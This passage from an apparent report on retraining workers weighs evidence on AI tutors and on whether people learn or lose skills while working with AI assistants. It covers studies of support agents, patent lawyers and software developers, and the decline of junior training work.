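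Getting people to try an AI tutor may not be enough to help them learn, either. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) describes a randomized trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Nearly all pupils with access tried it, but they consulted it after only 17 percent of their mistakes and learned about as much as pupils without it.

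About as many adults as children ignored the tutor, even though adults who have chosen a course and need a job have stronger reasons to study. Adults and children may ignore it for different reasons. A nine-year-old may not want to read at all, while an adult may be studying hard with something else.

Per Scholas has since tested Coach, an AI career coach from CareerVillage, in two pilots involving more than 300 learners in total. One approach left the use of Coach flexible, and the other built it into weekly career lessons from the start. With the second approach, 92 percent of learners used Coach, and 89 percent of those studying cybersecurity earned a certificate.

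This suggests that a timetable can solve much of the problem of learners not using the tool. The certification rate is harder to interpret, because Per Scholas doesn't mention random assignment or give the rate under the flexible approach. Coach gives career advice instead of teaching technical skills, and learners who opened it in a lesson didn't necessarily get much from it.

### From skills to jobs and pay

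A tutor can improve a skill without improving a worker's pay. The job-training studies measured different steps between the two:

| Study | Comparison | Skill | Certificate | Job | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy tutor, 2012 | Other sailors, not randomized | Large lead, except in security | Not compared | Not tested | Not tested |
| Veterans' course | None | No comparison | No comparison | Nearly all who sought IT work found it | $54,500 to $73,000 at the start |
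| Per Scholas tutor | Randomized | Not reported | 25% more likely within a month | Not public | Not public |
| Per Scholas career coach | Flexible use, apparently not randomized | Not reported | 89% in cybersecurity | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the veterans' course has published results on jobs and pay, and it had no comparison group. The Per Scholas tutor trial has the strongest design, but its published results go no further than certification. There is therefore no public evidence from a randomized trial that an AI tutor has raised a retrained worker's pay.

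The American Institutes for Research (AIR) and Per Scholas are testing AI tools for the job search, which teaching software does little to shorten. AIR's *Accelerating Careers Through AI* (2026) describes tools that help learners adapt their CVs, practise interviews and compare their skills with job descriptions. The researchers will track employment and earnings, but their final report is due in summer 2028, when both the tools and the jobs may have changed considerably.

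### The outlook for IT support

Both tutors taught IT support, which suits AI tutoring because learners do much of the work on a computer, where software can follow each step and check whether the fault is fixed. An AI agent can use the same access to fix the fault itself. The best evidence for AI tutoring in job training therefore comes from an occupation where AI might also do much of the work, as Peterson's theory would predict.

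The evidence so far suggests that demand for technicians will decline slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a fall of only 3 percent over ten years, and technicians who retire or change occupation will still leave vacancies. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, which included IT support, found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours.

But the Danish data end in 2024, and the more recent American payroll records show less hiring of young workers in exposed occupations. Those records combine many occupations, so they don't show how much hiring has fallen in IT support.

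The outlook also depends on the level a course reaches. An entry certificate covers many standard faults, which AI is likely to take over first. The Navy's tutor was designed to reach a higher level. Its graduates solved 65 percent of the "hard" faults they attempted, against 17 percent for the classroom group. Only they attempted any "very hard" faults, and they solved three out of five. If AI takes over the routine requests, the clerk may gain more from a tutor that brings her to this level in four months than from one that gets her the entry certificate in three. She would still have to convince an employer that someone with four months' training can do such work, which many of the veterans could not do at first.

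## Studies of workers who learn while using AI on the job

Workers can also learn new tasks without taking a course. If they pick up skills as they work with AI, they need fewer and shorter courses, but if AI does the thinking for them, they may need more training each time their work changes. Someone with a good AI assistant can produce good work without learning anything, so researchers can tell whether workers are learning only by testing them without the AI.

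### Gains that remain without the AI

The largest of these studies covers the clerk's present occupation. In *Generative AI at work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond analysed more than three million chats between customers and 5,172 support agents at a business software company. When a customer wrote, an AI assistant showed the agent possible replies and links to the company's technical documents. The agent could paste a reply, edit it, ignore it, or read the documents and write her own. The assistant was trained on what the company's best agents had written, so beginners saw throughout the day how an expert might answer.

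Agents got the assistant at different times, so Riva and colleagues could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The researchers found that the assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents resolved 30 percent more. The most skilled became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

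Agents kept part of their productivity gain during outages, when they had to work without the assistant. Suppose a new agent resolved 2 issues an hour before she had the assistant and 2.6 with it. If she resolves 2.3 during an outage, half of her improvement comes from what she has learned and half from the assistant.

This is good evidence of learning because the agents were serving real customers and had months to learn. But outages may come at unusually busy or quiet times, and the study covers only one company. The agents also got better at a job they already had. Displaced workers can't learn this way because they have no job, and the clerk would be improving at work that AI might take over.

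*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter experiment comparing people with different levels of education. Each of 1,174 adults in Argentina received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria. Participants had to read a report, work out the cause and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered three questions about the problem without AI.

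| Effect of access to AI | Less educated | More educated |
|---|---|---|
| On the task, with AI | 1.24 SD | 0.83 SD |
| On the questions afterwards, without AI | 0.17 SD | 0.07 SD |

People in the less educated group had at most a high school diploma and had completed less than half of a further degree or course. Only this group's gain, 0.17 standard deviations, is statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' gains could be due to chance.

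Surprisingly, neither group did worse, even though 64 percent of the people who used the assistant pasted its full text into their answer. The gain came from the open question, which asked participants to explain the cause of the problem to the boss, so they had understood something about the answer they submitted. But they answered this question only a few minutes later and about the same problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have diagnosed a new one alone.

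*Coach not crutch* (2025) randomly assigned people to practise writing with AI or alone, then tested them a day later. Those who had practised with AI improved more. In a second experiment, people who had only seen a cover letter written by AI, which they could not edit, did as well as people who had used the tool. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing good examples, which would also help explain why the support agents learned.

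### When AI replaces practice

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a clear loss in learning among 52 software developers who bear on this question. All used the programming language Python regularly, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A random half could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

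The developers with AI averaged about 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 percent, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some developers spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that people who supervise AI-written code also need. The developers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably useful practice.

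Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | Developers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
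| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The first three groups averaged 69 percent, weighted by size, about the same as the developers without AI. They avoided the loss but don't seem to have learned more than they would have without it. Developers who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had AI write everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher.

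These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the chatbot, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to stop and learn. But an employer with a long queue of support requests gives workers much the same incentive.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a smaller difference with logic puzzles. When later working alone, people who had asked AI for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. These participants also chose whether to use AI, so weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help.

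The study by Wiles and colleagues, which Shen and Tamkin summarise, comes closest to testing a change of occupation. Consultants without a technical background used AI to do data science, but could not perform as well once they lost access. The researchers compared AI to an "exoskeleton". Someone can therefore use AI to do part of a new job without learning it, and may have to learn it if she moves to an employer that uses different tools.

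Experienced workers may also lose skills. Riva and colleagues describe a study of doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. After the doctors began using AI routinely, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload might explain the fall. The AI was also a detection system, not a chatbot.

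Riva and colleagues distinguish this kind of loss, known as deskilling, from "never-skilling", in which a beginner never acquires the skill. Never-skilling is the greater danger in retraining, because a newcomer has no earlier skill to recover.

### What prior knowledge adds

A trial with patent lawyers suggests that people who already know a field learn more from working with AI. The economist David Autor conducted the trial with six Google researchers, and Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* (2026) summarises it. At 11 American law firms, 90 lawyers chosen by lottery received an AI drafting assistant for three months, while 43 others worked without one (Park, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, 2026).

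Each lawyer drafted part of a patent application after about ten days and another after about 90. Lawyers from a separate firm marked the drafts without knowing who had used AI. The assistant raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations the first time and 0.38 the second. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than senior ones.

On day 90, everyone also corrected an error-filled draft without AI. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant scored 0.45 SD higher than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than other juniors, but their scores varied more, with more strong and more weak results.

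A likely reason is that senior lawyers can judge what the assistant suggests. Suppose it writes that a lid "must" have a metal hinge. A senior lawyer knows that "must" could let a competitor copy the lid with a plastic hinge, so she deletes the word. Each time she catches such a mistake, she practises the skill that the final task tested. A junior lawyer may leave the word in because the sentence reads well.

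The juniors' result means that they learned about as much as juniors without AI, not that they learned nothing, and they produced better drafts. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, called for lawyers to critique drafts twice, three months apart, but Park lists only the review on day 90. Without an earlier score, nobody can tell how much either group improved.

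Only 24 juniors completed the review, seven of them without AI. A simple comparison of groups that small has a margin of error of about 0.9 SD, so the juniors' true gain could be as large as the seniors'. The seniors' margin is about 0.5 SD before any statistical adjustments. The task also resembled senior lawyers' usual work, and juniors may have learned something about drafting that the task didn't measure. Google funded the trial, and the firms do patent work for the company (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*).

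General experience may not be enough. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers with AI scored lower on average than those without it at every level of coding experience, because the library was new to all of them. Computer support would be just as new to the clerk, despite her years at work.

The support agents are the main exception, since beginners gained most from the assistant and the agents as a group kept some of the gain. Faster feedback may explain the difference. Agents soon hear from customers whether their advice worked, while a badly worded patent may cause no trouble until a court case years later. Computer support is more like customer support in this way, which is encouraging for the clerk.

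### Junior work as a training ground

Many occupations have no course that teaches the whole job. A new technician resets passwords and replaces cables, and by doing so learns how the company's systems connect and which faults tend to occur together. A senior colleague checks her work and gives her harder cases. The employer can afford to train her this way because the routine work is useful in itself.

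Suppose a trainee costs $60,000 in her first year, including the senior technician's time, and does routine work worth $50,000. The employer pays a net $10,000 to have an experienced technician later. If AI can do the same routine work for $5,000, her work saves the employer only $5,000, and the net cost of training her rises to $55,000. She may also leave for a competitor once she is trained. An employer could therefore stop hiring beginners even if it expects to need experienced technicians in five years.

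The evidence supports only parts of this argument about incentives. Payroll records show fewer young workers in exposed occupations, but they don't show what those workers would have learned. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that AI is removing the conditions in which a whole generation would build expertise, a prediction that will take years to test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this is difficult partly because the trials that measure learning cover few people, and records of AI use, which cover many, don't show what they learned.

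Most of the junior software developers interviewed in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) say that learning through AI is shallower than learning by reading, research, and trial and error. In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors no longer ask senior colleagues routine questions, such as which library to use, because AI answers them. They still ask seniors about business rules and the design of the whole system. Answering fewer routine questions could make better use of seniors' time, but it also gives them fewer chances to notice what juniors have misunderstood.

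Workers can also gain experience outside routine work, which may teach slowly because useful problems come up at random among many that teach nothing new. After 16 weeks of practice on selected problems, graduates of the Navy tutor repaired more faults than sailors with nearly ten years' experience. An employer could replace lost junior work with this kind of practice if it were willing to pay for the hours.

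Some employers seem to be redesigning junior jobs instead. PwC found that advertisements for beginners in occupations exposed to AI increasingly list skills that employers used to expect from experienced staff, such as managing people. An advertisement doesn't show whether the job has changed, or how a beginner is supposed to have learned these skills.

Riva and colleagues propose that people who are still learning attempt a task before using AI, and that employers test what staff can do without it. Nordqvist suggests that employees explain the reasoning behind a draft. Both say these ideas still need testing. The changes would also take time. A trainee who spends 15 minutes on each of eight requests a day before asking AI would use two hours, or a quarter of her working day. Her employer would pay for those hours, but her next employer may get part of the benefit.

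### When unaided skill affects pay

If AI is almost always available, the ability to work during an outage is worth little in most jobs. If the system fails for 20 hours in a 2,000-hour working year, a technician who gets twice as much done as her colleagues in those hours adds about 1 percent to her yearly output. The ability is worth more in a hospital or on a ship, where an unsolved fault can be dangerous.

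Unaided skill matters more to pay when it improves what a worker does with AI. An employer has little reason to pay someone whose work with AI is no better than what the AI produces alone. Riva and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining the two tended to help when people were already better than AI at the task. In another study they describe, the most skilled quarter of workers beat an AI agent working alone in 74 percent of comparisons, and the least skilled quarter in 27 percent. The researchers estimated skill from the same results, which exaggerates the gap.

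AI can also reduce skilled workers' pay advantage by helping other workers. In the Argentine experiment, the more educated group led the less educated group by 0.55 standard deviations without AI but by only 0.14 with it.

Unaided skill is also valuable in two other situations. First, many employers ask for a certificate or test applicants before hiring them, and applicants may have to earn the certificate or pass the test without AI even if they will use it every day afterwards. Second, some jobs require a person to answer for the result. Nordqvist points out that American patent lawyers must check the accuracy of what they file, whichever tool wrote it. Someone who can't find the errors can't do that job properly, though employers may not notice for some time.

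The loss of junior work is more serious if AI replaces the middle level of a skill, as Peterson assumes. People usually have to pass through that level to become experts, and employers have paid them while they did. If employers stop, workers will have to pay for those years themselves unless governments or training programmes do.
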